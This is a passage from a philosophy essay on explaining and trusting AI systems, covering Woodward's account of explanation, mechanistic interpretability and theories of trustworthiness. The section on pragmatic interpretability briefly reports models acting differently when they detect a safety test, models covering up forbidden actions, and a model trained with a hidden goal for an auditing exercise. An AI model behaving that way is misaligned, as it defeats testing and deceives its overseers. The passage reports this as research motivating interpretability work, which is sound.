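The calculation also shows how an average can hide large effects. If the bank approves half of all applicants, the means above imply that refused applicants average 10 thousand and 8 years. Compared with them, her income adds 30 and her years subtract 30. The +5 for income in the table is therefore the average of +30 and −20, which nearly cancel out. Merrick and Taly found the same effect in a model that predicts bicycle rentals. The hour of the day had an average attribution of only 3 rentals in a prediction of 210, but it was the largest factor in over 60% of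 the one-to-one comparisons.

In real loan data from Lending Club, the choice of contrast mattered less than in our example. Merrick and Taly's model predicted whether borrowers would default, and it gave one high-income borrower a score of 0.28, too high for acceptance. When this borrower was compared with all applicants, who averaged 0.14, recently opened accounts added 0.10 to the score, while credit score, income and the ratio of debt to income added nothing. When the borrower was compared with accepted applicants, who averaged 0.05, the accounts added 0.11 and the other three features added 0.02 or 0.03 each. Recently opened accounts were therefore the main reason in both comparisons. Merrick and Taly say that without the second comparison we would wrongly think the other three features unimportant. On Woodward's view, those features are unimportant to why the borrower scored higher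 than applicants in general, but matter a little to why the borrower scored higher than accepted applicants.

### Choosing the variables

Woodward's test is easy to pass. "Your score was 50 and the threshold is 60" passes because a score of 60 would have led to approval, but it did not answer what any of the four people asked about the refusal. Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, objects that Woodward's account does not effectively constrain which variables an explanation should use.

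Hitchcock and Woodward provide part of the reply in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, where they try to say what makes some explanations deeper than others. As Buijsman presents their account, a deeper explanation answers more questions about what would have been different. The loan formula is therefore a deeper explanation than the score alone, because we can also use it to work out the effect of a change in income or years. Buijsman adds that variables should be abstract, but not so abstract that they bring in irrelevant factors. If a pigeon has learned to peck at anything red and pecks at something scarlet, "because it was red" is a better explanation than "because it was scarlet", since the pigeon would have pecked at other shades of red too. "Because it saw red, or got food, or felt a tickle on the chin" covers even more cases, but it is too abstract, since food and tickling had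 nothing to do with this peck.

These standards rank explanations without reference to an audience. They don't determine how deep an explanation the applicant needs, or how large an error ε she should accept. Woodward's defenders can say that she settles both when she asks her question, but then the question includes more than a fact and a contrast class.

### Wayne's objection

Wayne argued in 2026 that this approach gives context too small a role. He first considers accounts he calls theory-relative, in which an explanation also needs the right connection to a broader theory. Lina Jansson requires a higher-level law that licenses the explanation. Suppose we say that an aluminium conductor warped and a copper one didn't because heat flows much faster through copper. Wayne thinks that this explanation, on its own, resembles Molière's joke that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive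 virtue". On Jansson's account, it succeeds because a general law about heat conduction in metals permits the inference, within certain ranges of temperature and pressure.

Marc Lange asks whether a quantity is a natural property, roughly one that enters "as a unit" when we explain the law we are using. A seesaw tips to the right because this lowers its centre of mass, and the centre of mass appears as a single quantity in the formula for gravitational energy. We could also calculate a centre of mass for a system of charged particles, but it would be just a combination of numbers with no role in an explanation.

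These accounts still allow only one best explanation once we have fixed the question and the theory. Wayne used to hold such a view. In the University of Guelph's *Science Helps Make Sense of the World* (2013), he said that a model built merely to fit observations might make predictions, but it explains only through its relation to the larger theory. He now thinks that a scientific community's other aims can also help determine what counts as an explanation, and he supports this with two main cases.

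Archimedes' principle states that a fluid pushes an object up with a force equal to the weight, W, of the fluid the object displaces. In hydrodynamics, the force comes from the higher pressure on the object's lower surface. For a box of height H and base area A in a fluid of density ρ, the pressure difference between the bottom and top is ρgH, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Multiplying by the area gives ρgHA, which equals W. In this derivation W is only a product of density, gravity and volume, so for Lange it isn't a natural property. But we can also derive the principle from the conservation of energy. When the object rises by a distance d, fluid of weight W in effect sinks by d and loses W × d of energy. Here W appears as a single quantity from the start, and Lange concludes that this makes W explanatory everywhere, even in hydrodynamics.

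Wayne finds it odd that an explanation in one field should owe its status to a derivation in another. He thinks the principle explains the force in hydrodynamics because people in that field want to intervene and control things, and they can use the principle to predict, for example, that doubling the weight of displaced water doubles the force. This is a reasonable objection to Lange, but it hardly counts against Woodward's account. Woodward requires an explanation to show what would happen if we changed something, such as the displaced weight, and Wayne cites him in support.

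**Gravitational waves** are a harder case for Woodward. Physicists have two ways to model the waves from two black holes or neutron stars spiraling into each other. The older, post-Newtonian method divides space into a near and a far zone, uses a different approximation to Einstein's equations in each, and matches the results at the boundary. The newer method, from 2006, uses effective field theory from particle physics. It treats the bodies as points and gives them quantum-like properties that are impossible in Einstein's theory. Within months it reproduced results that had taken years to derive by the older method, and its predictions are now more accurate and cover more cases.

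Wayne used to argue that only the post-Newtonian models explain the waves, because only they have the right connection to Einstein's theory. He now thinks the newer models are genuine explanations too, for a community that aims at the kind of understanding they provide. Physicists at first saw these models as tools for calculation, but many came to value them for that understanding. The same techniques work in fluid dynamics and the physics of materials, and they let physicists reason about gravitational systems without calculating everything from first principles.

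He calls his position constrained contextualism and sets three limits so that it doesn't accept just any explanation. First, only the established epistemic aims of science count, such as prediction, intervention, accurate representation, understanding, and realism, by which he means knowledge of unobservable things. Obtaining funding or public support doesn't count. Second, an explanation must be consistent with the mathematics and empirical content of the relevant theory. Third, its content must serve the aim, whatever the community says about it.

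The second limit fits awkwardly with the newer wave models, since Wayne himself says their assumptions are impossible in Einstein's theory. He could reply that the models match the theory's results, even if they don't describe the world as the theory does. But then Woodward could accept them too. If the models correctly show how the waves would differ with a heavier black hole, they may pass Woodward's test despite the fictions used in the calculation.

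Wayne also mentions a deeper disagreement in quantum mechanics. Supporters of the Copenhagen interpretation and of the pilot wave theory had the same formalism and evidence. Copenhagen supporters wanted predictions and some understanding, so they were satisfied when a few principles unified many phenomena. Pilot wave supporters wanted to know what unobservable particles are doing, so unification was not enough for them.

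The first limit makes it hard to extend Wayne's position to people affected by AI systems. It excludes a bank's wish to reduce complaints, which Nyrup and Robinson's definition counts as a purpose, but it also seems to exclude an applicant's wish to get a loan, since neither is an aim of science.

### The reply to Potochnik

Constrained contextualism requires explanation to go together with a community's other aims. Angela Potochnik, another philosopher of science, writes that in science "success with one aim often inhibits success with other aims". For example, a model that picks out the one cause that makes the difference may omit details needed for accurate predictions.

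Wayne replies that how often this happens is an empirical question. Woodward has described many cases in which the same causal knowledge lets scientists explain, predict and intervene, and Archimedes' principle is another. Wayne limits his view to such cases and makes no claim about how common they are.

The reply succeeds against Potochnik's strongest claim but creates a difficulty for Wayne. The examples that answer her best are those in which the same knowledge serves explanation, prediction and intervention equally well. In such cases, communities with any of these aims should accept the same explanations, so context makes no difference and the examples illustrate contextualism poorly. The communities' standards diverge only if each community's aim favours a different explanation, which is the sort of tension Potochnik describes.

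### Whether a different aim is a different question

Woodward's defenders can reply to Wayne, as they did in the case of the loan applicant, that physicists who want a method that works across many fields are asking a different question from those who want a realistic description. According to Wayne, the traditional view already treats causal, mathematical and unifying explanations as answers to different kinds of question.

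The reply works in some cases. Suppose the bank replaces its rule with a neural network that gives the same scores. One team wants to predict the network's decisions, so the formula "income plus 5 times years" is enough. Another wants to stop the network from counting years, so it needs to know which parts of the network do so. Both teams ask why the network refused the applicant, but the first wants to know which changes to her file would alter the result, while the second wants to know which changes to the network would. Once they make this clear, each can accept the other's answer.

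This view is less convincing when the two sides keep disagreeing. Jansson, in *Causal Theories of Explanation and the Challenge of Explanatory Disagreement*, argues that causal theories have trouble accounting for disputes about what explains what, even if we accept their account of causes. The Copenhagen and pilot wave physicists knew that they had different aims and still thought that they disagreed. A philosopher who claims they were only asking different questions needs evidence beyond the fact that this would save the theory.

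A defender of this view can always reply that two correct explanations answer different questions, because anything that affects which explanation is right can be made part of the question. But if there is no limit on what can be included, no example could show that a fully stated question has two correct answers, since the defender would count any such example as two questions. Van Fraassen could accept this version of the view, because he already includes the relevance relation in the question. The view would still imply that conflicting answers to exactly the same question can't both be right, but few contextualists deny that.

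To make a more substantial claim, defenders have to decide in advance what counts as part of a question. They might include the fact to be explained, the contrast class and the variables, but exclude the asker's further aims. The view could then turn out to be false, and the quantum case is some evidence against it. It holds for the loan rule, where the applicant's details, the reference population and the formula determine a single set of numbers. More complicated models are a harder test, because attribution methods can give different results for them even when everyone has the same aim and uses the same reference population.

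## The view that explainability can be tested on the model itself

If context determines only which question someone asks, something about the model must determine the answer. For the loan rule, that something is easy to identify, because the formula "income plus 5 times years" is the whole model. Nobody writes such a formula for a neural network. Training adjusts the network's weights until its outputs are good, and the engineers who run the training usually don't know how the network produces them. Some researchers still think that a trained network contains something an explanation can describe correctly or incorrectly, regardless of who asks for it.

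### The explanation inside a network

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) present the most ambitious version of this view in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They start from the fact that neural networks generalise, which means that they give good answers for cases outside their training data. They could not do this by memorisation alone. The world has regularities that let us describe it briefly. For example, we can record the motion of a pendulum with an equation and a starting position instead of a list of every position. Training data contains such regularities, and a network that generalises has captured some of them in its internal structure. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the idealised explanation of a network's behaviour in terms of this learned structure an "ur-explanation", from the German prefix meaning "original".

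An ur-explanation consists of computations over representations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi follow the philosopher Jacqueline Harding in setting three conditions for a pattern of activations (the values that a network's units take for a given input) to represent a property. Suppose one unit in a loan network seems to represent years in the job. First, we must be able to work out the years from the unit's value. Second, the network must use this information, so that its scores become less accurate if we erase it. Third, the unit must be able to misrepresent the years. If we replace the unit's value for our applicant with its value for someone with 5 years in the job, the network should score her as if she had 5 years too, and give her 40 + 25 = 65 instead of 50.

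An explanation has explanatory faithfulness to the extent that it matches the ur-explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi measure this by how closely the intermediate values that the explanation predicts match the network's activations at each layer, over some distribution of input data.

Two tiny loan networks, A and B, could each compute a score by adding the values of two hidden units. In network A, the units hold the income and 5 times the years. In network B, they hold the income plus the years, and 4 times the years. Network A scores our applicant as 40 + 10 and network B as 42 + 8, so both give her 50, and they will agree about every other applicant. The explanation "it works out 5 times the years and adds the income" has behavioural faithfulness to both networks, but explanatory faithfulness only to A. This is true whether the engineer, the auditor or the applicant asks for the explanation,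 and whatever their reasons for asking.

### What makes an explanation mechanistic

Ayonrinde and Jaburi count an explanation as valid mechanistic interpretability only if it is model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

A **model-level** explanation is about the neural network, not the larger system around it. A language model only calculates probabilities for the next piece of text. A chatbot also needs a method for choosing which piece to use, and may include a search tool or several models. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore treat reading a chain of thought as a way of explaining the system rather than the model.

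An **ontic** explanation refers to real things. The explanation that a pen fell off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle into it has a sequence of causes, but it is not ontic because the aether does not exist.

A **causal-mechanistic** explanation gives every step from cause to result. For example, a heated metal rod expands because its atoms vibrate more vigorously and so move further apart. The general law that all metals expand when heated is not enough, because it leaves out these steps. "The cube is heavy because it is made of tungsten atoms" also falls short, because it mentions real things but no steps.

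*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes a **falsifiable** explanation as one that makes predictions we can test. If we claim that the second unit in network A holds 5 times the years, we predict that setting it to 25 will raise our applicant's score to 65.

These conditions are stricter than Woodward's. The loan formula correctly predicts how network B's decisions would change with the applicant's details, so on Buijsman's version of Woodward's account it explains why B refused her. But it isn't a mechanistic explanation of B, because B never calculates 5 times the years as a separate step. Someone who thinks context determines what counts as an explanation could say that these conditions address only one question among several, namely how the network computes its output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves say that other kinds of interpretability may be just as useful,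 and that researchers settled on model-level explanations by historical accident.

### Whether there is only one ur-explanation

If a network had several ur-explanations, an explanation might match one but not another, so it matters whether there is only one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say they argue for uniqueness in an appendix, where they adapt the "no miracles" argument for scientific realism. The philosopher Hilary Putnam held that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were badly wrong. For example, engineers use the theory of relativity to make satellite navigation work, so the theory is probably close to the truth, and the things it describes probably exist.

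Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply this argument twice. First, a neural network is like a theory in that it condenses past data and predicts new cases. Its success would be a miracle if its representations corresponded to nothing in the world, so it probably contains representations and an ur-explanation. Second, suppose a researcher's explanation predicts the network's activations very well at every layer, and experiments confirm that these activations are representations. This success would also be a miracle if the researcher's explanation had little to do with the ur-explanation, so the two are probably close.

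The argument gives some reason to think that there is something to find, though Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that a network might also succeed with a patchwork of memorised answers and rules of thumb. They conclude that ur-explanations are well defined and unique, but no step in the argument supports uniqueness. A successful account can be true without being the only true account. Archimedes' principle, for example, has one valid derivation from water pressure and another from the conservation of energy. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves mention two apparently valid explanations of the same model that contradict each other.

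The view could still hold if more than one explanation fit the model. If three explanations matched a network's activations equally well, many others would still fail to match, whoever asked. But a request for "the" explanation would then not settle which of the three to give, and the audience's preferences might decide that.

### The full trace of a computation

The clearest candidate for an explanation that doesn't depend on context is one that Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention only to set it aside. Every network has what they call a straightforward explanation of each output, which is a record of the entire computation. If a network f gives the output y for the input x, the record amounts to a formal proof that f(x) = y. For network B and our applicant, it reads:

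40 + 2 = 42, 4 × 2 = 8, 42 + 8 = 50.

This record does not depend on anyone's interests or background knowledge, and anyone who repeats the computation will get the same one. It also seems to meet all four conditions for a valid explanation. It is about the network alone, it contains only values that occur, each step produces the next, and anyone can check it for mistakes. It gets a perfect score on the layer-by-layer measure of explanatory faithfulness because its values are the activations themselves.

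Ayonrinde and Jaburi say such explanations are typically not good, because they are neither concise nor illuminating. A network with a billion weights does roughly a billion multiplications for each word or piece of a word. Someone who checked one per second would need more than 30 years, and she would then know only that the network had computed the output correctly for that input. She wouldn't know which features of the input mattered, or what the network would do with a slightly different input.

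The trace lacks compression. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that understanding something is closely related to being able to describe it briefly by using its regularities. They add that compression alone isn't enough, since a zip file is shorter than the original document but no easier to understand. An explanation has to compress in a way that helps someone understand, so we need to know who that someone is. Matching the computation is the part of explanation that is most clearly independent of context, but an explanation can match it fully and still be nearly useless.

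### What depends on the interpreter

Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept this consequence. They hold that the best explanation depends on the interpreter in two ways.

Explanations are **theory-laden**, because they depend on the concepts and assumptions that people bring to them. For example, a sparse autoencoder is a popular tool for breaking a network's activations into candidate concepts. It finds these concepts without labelled examples, but it still relies on researchers' assumptions that only a few concepts are active at a time and that the network represents each one in a simple, linear way. If these assumptions are wrong for a particular network, the concepts may be wrong too.

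Explanations are also **value-laden**, because they depend on what people want to do with them. Someone who has to guarantee that a critical system is safe needs a more precise explanation than someone who wants to monitor or steer a model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote Dmitry's Koan, a maxim by the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob: "There is only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision." A perfectly precise explanation would include a lot of noise as well as useful information. They add, at Nora Belrose's suggestion, that we must also choose how to measure precision.

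The choice of measure can decide whether an explanation passes. Suppose the bank's network gives every applicant half a point less than the loan formula does. An engineer who accepts errors of up to one point will call the formula a good explanation. An auditor might measure precision by whether the formula correctly predicts the network's decisions. It does for nearly everyone, but an applicant with exactly 60 points by the formula gets 59.5 from the network, which refuses her. If many applicants are close to the threshold, the auditor may reject an explanation that the engineer accepts.

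They still agree on all the facts. Given a set of inputs, a level of precision and a way of measuring it, whether an explanation matches the network does not depend on which of them is asking. After Ayonrinde and Jaburi's concession, only this remains independent of the asker. The standard for passing and the ranking of the explanations that pass both depend on the asker.

Their account also allows for a network that nobody can explain. If a network relied on "alien concepts", which no human could grasp even with help, it would have an ur-explanation that nobody could understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think mechanistic interpretability has to assume this is rare. They call the assumption the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, but they don't argue for it. In its weaker form, the principle is that people can understand most of the important behaviour of neural networks. An auditor who wants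 to know whether a model is explainable, and not just whether it has a mechanism, needs this assumption to hold for people like her.

### A criterion that auditors could apply

Merry and colleagues include context in their definition of explanation. Under this definition, an explanation must be accurate, use language that its audience understands, and achieve its purpose. They then look for a test of whether a whole model is inherently explainable, partly because regulators can't audit a standard of "we know it when we see it".

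To apply the test, we draw the model as a graph, with a node for each operation and arrows for the flow of data. We then annotate parts of the graph, giving for each part a hypothesis about what it does and evidence that the hypothesis is true. Merry and colleagues compare this with medicine, where a patient can understand the hypothesis that beta-blockers reduce performance anxiety by suppressing a raised heart rate, and a pharmacologist can check the trials behind it. For a model, the evidence could be a mathematical derivation, or an experiment in which researchers remove a part and see what changes. The evidence only has to show that the hypothesis is true of the model, even if the model is wrong about the world.

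The annotations need structural coverage, meaning that every node belongs to an annotated part, and compositional coverage, meaning that they also describe how the parts combine. Without compositional coverage, we might know how a model treats age and blood pressure separately but not whether it adds or multiplies their effects. A model with both kinds of coverage passes the test. Merry and colleagues describe the test as sufficient but not necessary, so a model that fails it may be explainable in some other way.

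Merry and colleagues use PREDICT as their main example. About a third of primary care practices in New Zealand use this model to estimate a patient's five-year risk of cardiovascular disease. Its makers fitted it to the records of about 400,000 patients. It has 12 predictors, such as age, smoking and diabetes, and three interactions between predictors. Merry and colleagues wrote an annotation for each predictor, four more for groups of related predictors, and one for the whole model.

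A calculation shows why the composition matters. The risk for a woman is

risk = 1 − 0.9832^m

where m is the product of the multipliers for her risk factors. A woman of average age, blood pressure and cholesterol, and in the reference group for everything else, has m = 1 and a risk of 1.68%. Smoking multiplies m by 1.86, which gives 3.10%. Atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, multiplies it by 2.44, which gives 4.05%. If a doctor added the two increases for a woman with both, she would estimate a risk of 5.47%. The model multiplies 1.86 by 2.44 and gives 7.40%.

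Merry and colleagues drafted the annotations with generative AI and then checked them by hand, but some errors remain. One hypothesis gives former smokers a 15–25% higher risk than people who never smoked, but the evidence below it gives multipliers of 1.09 for women and 1.08 for men, an increase of only 8–9%. Another annotation describes all the coefficients in the demographic group as statistically significant, although the one for family history is not significant for women. These mistakes are easy to correct, and PREDICT would probably pass with better annotations, but the published explanation doesn't meet the paper's requirement that every annotation be valid.

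### Whether this is a test of the model alone

The smoking error is an error whether or not readers notice it, because 1.09 is not an increase of 15%. Merry and colleagues say that readers who accept the case study provide evidence that their framework works, but their acceptance doesn't make the figure correct. Part of the test therefore depends only on the model.

Other parts depend on people, since a claim is verifiable only if its audience accepts the method of checking it. The method then determines whether the claim is correct, but the choice of method depends largely on the audience. If the bank's managers accept a salesman's demonstration but the auditor wants a derivation, the same claim about the same network may be verifiable for the managers but not for her.

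Audiences also decide which explanations are worth having. Merry and colleagues consider a regression with 10,000 inputs. We can annotate every input with its coefficient and add that the model sums all the contributions. Every statement is true and the coverage is complete, so the regression passes the formal test. But they call this explanation "explanatorily vacuous" and say that it would probably fail because its audience would learn nothing from it. They later say that extremely large regressions are not inherently explainable. Since the regression's coverage is complete, that judgment must depend on the audience.

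Something similar happens with neural networks. Merry and colleagues describe a small, densely connected network with 37 nodes and 336 connections. They argue that it fails the criterion because nobody could search its roughly 10^101 sets of connections to find the meaningful parts. But an engineer could annotate each node with "adds its inputs using these weights and applies this function", and then describe how each layer feeds the next. Her explanation would cover the whole network, and she could check all of it. To exclude it, we would have to say that the annotations aren't meaningful, and she might reply that they are meaningful to her. Unless the criterion specifies an audience, something very much like the straightforward explanation, which every network has, would satisfy it.

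The criterion is therefore best understood as a test of a model together with an audience and a purpose. If a regulator required that a qualified statistician be able to check each annotation and use the whole set to find unfair treatment, applicants, bankers and engineers could still agree on whether a model met that standard, even if some of them would have preferred a different requirement.

### Scoring faithfulness and complexity

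A more recent paper, *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, including Ayonrinde, 2026), separates what depends on the model from what depends on the audience. It uses category theory, a branch of mathematics suited to describing how parts combine, and distinguishes a model's parts and wiring from what those parts compute. It doesn't treat layers as the natural parts, because engineers can often spread the same computation over more layers or fit it into fewer.

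To be faithful, an explanation must contain enough information to reconstruct what each part computes. A vague description such as "a mathematical function" is true but not faithful, because nobody could rebuild the part from it. The reconstruction may be approximate, and the user chooses how to measure the error and how much of it to tolerate. Among the explanations that are faithful enough, Gauderis and colleagues prefer the least complex one, measured by its length in bits. The full trace of a large network scores badly on this measure.

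They can't measure the length of a human explanation directly, so they use an upper limit:

complexity ≤ cost of describing the model's parts and wiring + cost of relating the parts to human concepts

They call the effort needed to describe the model objective and the effort needed to relate it to human concepts subjective. Relating a part of the model to the concept "income" may take only a few words for a banker, but several pages for someone who has never seen a loan application.

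Gauderis and colleagues illustrate the objective measure with a small model that classifies an image's animal and colour from 64 inputs. They count 8 bits for each weight and 16 for each part or wire. Described as a single table of 256 weights, the model takes 2,096 bits. Dividing it into an animal part and a colour part that share an intermediate step reduces the total to 1,824 bits. The colour part doesn't need the shared step, so removing that link changes no outputs and reduces the total to 1,744 bits. The shortest description also separates the two tasks, which makes it easier to understand.

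Gauderis and colleagues say that the exact number of bits assigned to each part or wire matters less than the direction of the result. That holds for removing the link, which shortens the description whatever the numbers are, but not for dividing up the table. If each part or wire took more than about 75 bits instead of 16, the single table would be the shortest of the three descriptions. So even the objective measure, description length, depends on the choice of code. Gauderis and colleagues recommend choosing a code that gives shorter descriptions to the kinds of structure that people find easy to interpret. Where such a code is available, a shorter description of the model is also a better explanation overall, but the audience has then influenced the objective measure as well.

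They also give a rule for other codes, which is that a shorter description of the model improves the explanation only if it saves at least as many bits as it adds to the number needed to relate the parts to human concepts. An auditor and an engineer could agree on how many bits a description saves but disagree on how many it adds, and so prefer different descriptions of the same network.

### Judging interpretability by its use

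All of these proposals set a demanding standard, and two of the best-known interpretability teams have moved away from seeking complete explanations. Smith, Neel Nanda and six colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team had turned from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to pragmatic interpretability. The team now chooses problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measures its progress by empirical results.

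*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) compares this approach with ambitious interpretability, which aims at a complete account of a network's mechanisms. Pragmatic researchers judge their work by success at proxy tasks, problems on today's models that resemble those they expect with more powerful ones. They will use methods that ignore the model's internals if those work better. Ambitious researchers judge their work by how faithful an explanation is and how well someone can use it to simulate the model. They argue that partial understanding can't rule out hidden failures or deception. But detailed analysis of the largest models is expensive and sometimes impossible, and most results so far come from small, controlled settings.

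In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda names as an influence a study by Anthropic of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers observed that the model behaved differently when there were signs of a safety test, which made the test results hard to interpret. They found a pattern of activations connected with awareness of being tested and suppressed it to see how the model behaved without it. Barez and colleagues point out that this intervention produced a concrete change relevant to safety, although it didn't fully explain how the awareness worked.

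Anthropic's interpretability team has since changed direction too. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that the team had historically aimed to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. It now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Complete accounts of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, and the practical need for interpretability was growing. Newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people learn less from reading the chain of thought. Anthropic also has to investigate unwanted behaviour, such as a model trying to cover up actions it was not allowed to take. Lindsey says these investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

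This change suggests that researchers can't yet write anything close to an ur-explanation of a large model, and that trying may not be the best use of their time. It doesn't show that there is nothing to find. An investigator who asks what led a model to cover up an action assumes that some answers are wrong, whatever she plans to do with the right one. Some proxy tasks even depend on a fact about the model that researchers know in advance. Barez and colleagues describe an exercise in which researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked several teams to discover it. The teams used different methods to look for the same goal.

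The change would count against the view if a good explanation only had to be useful. In *Evaluating Explanations*, however, Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat usefulness in practical tasks as one of several signs that an explanation is true, along with simplicity and successful predictions. An explanation can be useful without being true. Suppose the pattern that researchers label "awareness of a test" responds to artificial-sounding prompts instead. Suppressing it might still make the model behave more naturally in many safety tests, so the explanation would be useful. But anyone who used the label to predict the model's behavior in a realistic test would probably be wrong.

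## Whether trustworthiness belongs to a system or to a system in a use

A hospital considering buying a system that looks for cancer in medical scans would have to decide whether to trust it, even if engineers could explain every step of its calculations. Patients would face the same decision, and they might want different things from the system than the hospital does. Philosophers disagree about how much a system's trustworthiness depends on the system itself, and some deny that software can be trustworthy at all.

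### Being trusted and deserving it

Trust requires someone who trusts, but trustworthiness doesn't seem to, since we can call a doctor trustworthy without saying who trusts her. In *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, Durán and Pozzi (2025) describe trustworthiness as a property intrinsic to the person or thing we trust. They give the example of Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for over 20 years without medical qualifications. Her patients probably trusted her, but she was not trustworthy.

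So trustworthiness doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. It could still depend on the task (Alemi may have been a good driver), or on who is relying on her and in what circumstances. We can call someone trustworthy without mentioning any of these, but that proves little, since we also call people tall without naming a comparison.

Kearns (2022), in *Contextual Trust*, adds context as a fourth part of trust, so that A trusts B to do X in context C. Kearns lent a car to a friend who had earned his American licence in a quiet suburb, and the friend drove the wrong way down a one-way street in San Francisco. The friend may still drive alone in the suburb, but not in the city. Kearns argues that the fourth part is needed because some of the context, such as what A believes about B, can't be part of the action. This is a reply to the possible objection that three parts are enough because "driving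 in the city" is a different action.

That reply works for trust but not for trustworthiness. Kearns builds contexts only from facts about the truster and the truster's beliefs, including beliefs about the trustee's past record. Before the near-crash, nothing in those beliefs counted against letting the friend drive in the city, but he was untrustworthy there because he couldn't yet handle city streets. His trustworthiness depended on his skills and the streets, and we can account for both by describing the task more fully.

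The philosopher Karen Jones makes the truster matter more directly. On her account, we trust people when we expect them to be moved "directly and favorably" by the thought that we are counting on them. A nurse who cares about her own patients but no others would then be trustworthy only to some people. A scan-reading system doesn't care that anyone is counting on it, but we could adapt the account by keeping only its requirement of competence. The system would be trustworthy for a person if it worked accurately and consistently across all the uses she had for it. Two people with the same uses would have to reach the same verdict on its trustworthiness, so the truster would matter only by determining the task and the setting.

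### Simion and Kelp's theory

The most detailed theory that gives context a role is that of Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*. They are dissatisfied with official lists of what makes AI trustworthy, such as the seven requirements drawn up by the European Commission's expert group. A list doesn't explain why explainability or fairness belongs on it, so it may fail for unusual systems. Their own explanation is that to be trustworthy is to have a disposition to fulfil one's obligations. They define this in stages:

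1. A system is **maximally trustworthy** to do a thing if it has a maximally strong disposition to meet its obligations to do that thing.
2. Its **degree** of trustworthiness to do the thing depends on how close it comes to that maximum.
3. The sentence "this system is trustworthy" is true in a conversation if the system comes close enough to the maximum, for all the relevant things, to pass a **threshold** that the conversation sets.

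The threshold has a breadth, which is the range of tasks that count, and a depth, which is how strong the disposition must be for each task. If we call Ann a trustworthy physician, the word "physician" limits the tasks to things like diagnosing and prescribing. The speakers' practical interests narrow them further, so Ann's patients and her hospital's managers may have different tasks in mind. If we just call her trustworthy, only those interests determine which tasks count. Simion and Kelp also allow several acceptable sets of tasks, so people can be trustworthy in different ways.

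We can apply this to the cancer system, although Simion and Kelp don't say how to measure a disposition. Suppose the disposition's strength is how often the system succeeds under normal conditions.

| Task | Success rate | Patient requires | Hospital buyer requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise common tumours | 96% | 95% | 95% |
| Clear healthy scans | 92% | 90% | 90% |
| Finish each day's scans that day | 70% | Not relevant | 90% |

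The sentence "this system is trustworthy" is true when the patient says it but false when the buyer does, because he also cares about a task that the system does badly. Their interests differ in breadth. A second patient, who faces surgery without further tests, might care about the same two tasks as the first but require 99% for healthy scans. She would also be wrong to call the system trustworthy, because her interests differ from the first patient's in depth.

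All three can agree on every success rate. Once they state their standards, the only thing left to argue about is which standards are sensible. They may also disagree about which of two systems is more trustworthy, since Simion and Kelp define degrees of trustworthiness for one task at a time. If a rival system misses more tumours but works faster, the patient and the buyer could rank the two differently.

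The place of use can also change the system's success rate. A clinic with an older scanner might install the same system and find that it recognises only 80% of common tumours there. A patient at the clinic may have the same standards as the first patient, but the success rate is different. Someone has to test the system on the clinic's scans, and perhaps change the system or the scanner, because stating her standards more clearly won't help her.

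### Where a machine's obligations come from

A machine doesn't make promises, so Simion and Kelp derive its obligations from its functions. A heart ought to pump blood, and we say it is malfunctioning if it doesn't, without supposing it has a mind. Artefacts have design functions, which come from their makers' intentions. They can also acquire etiological functions through a history of success. Knives, for example, still exist partly because they have cut things in the past and this benefited people. If the two kinds of function conflict, the etiological function takes priority.

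This priority matters when the design is bad. Suppose designers produce a cancer-diagnosis system that can't recognise the simplest tumours, or even crashes whenever it encounters them. The system works exactly as designed, but cancer-diagnosis systems continue to exist partly because they recognise tumours, so this one ought to recognise them. It is therefore less trustworthy than an ordinary system.

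Simion and Kelp use the same case against the philosopher Katherine Hawley. She holds that to be trustworthy is "to live up to one's commitments" (quoted in Metapsychology's review of her book, *How To Be Trustworthy*). On her view, motives don't matter, and people can be trustworthy by making few commitments, as long as they keep them. If a machine's commitments come from its design, the bad cancer system keeps all of them. Hawley says that people also take on commitments by entering roles and relationships, so a machine might acquire some by being a cancer-diagnosis system. But Simion and Kelp point out that design plans belong to particular products, not to cancer-diagnosis systems in general. They add that Hawley's view would count a self-driving car as trustworthy if it never took on a commitment to drive anyone anywhere.

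Hawley's defenders could look for the commitments outside the design. A company that sells a "cancer-diagnosis system" has surely committed to providing something that finds common tumours. This solves the problem of bad design, but the company, rather than the system, then keeps or breaks the commitment. Simion and Kelp have a similar problem with new inventions. The first system of its kind has no history of success, so its obligations can come only from its design, even if that design is bad.

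Their theory also implies that trustworthiness is not strictly intrinsic. Suppose medical schools have long used faulty programs to teach students to catch a machine's mistakes, and a company sells them a copy of the bad cancer system for this purpose. The copy gives the same output as the original for every scan, but it may be trustworthy as a teaching tool while the original is untrustworthy as a diagnostic tool.

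The philosopher Dong-yong Choi doubts that having a function creates an obligation to fulfil it. In *Trustworthy AI*, Kelp and Simion (2024) reply that a thing ought to fulfil its function only when it is working normally in normal conditions. On this view, a satnav that nobody ever installs in a car breaches no obligation.

This reply has difficulty with the example of the clinic with the older scanner. If such scanners fall outside normal conditions, the system breaches no obligation by missing tumours there, and it may remain fully trustworthy while failing the clinic's patients. If they fall within normal conditions, the system's overall disposition is weaker, and this counts against it even at the first hospital. We could avoid both results by asking whether the system is trustworthy to recognise tumours at this clinic. But the theory would then require the system to have an obligation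 to recognise tumours there, and success at other hospitals may not create one.

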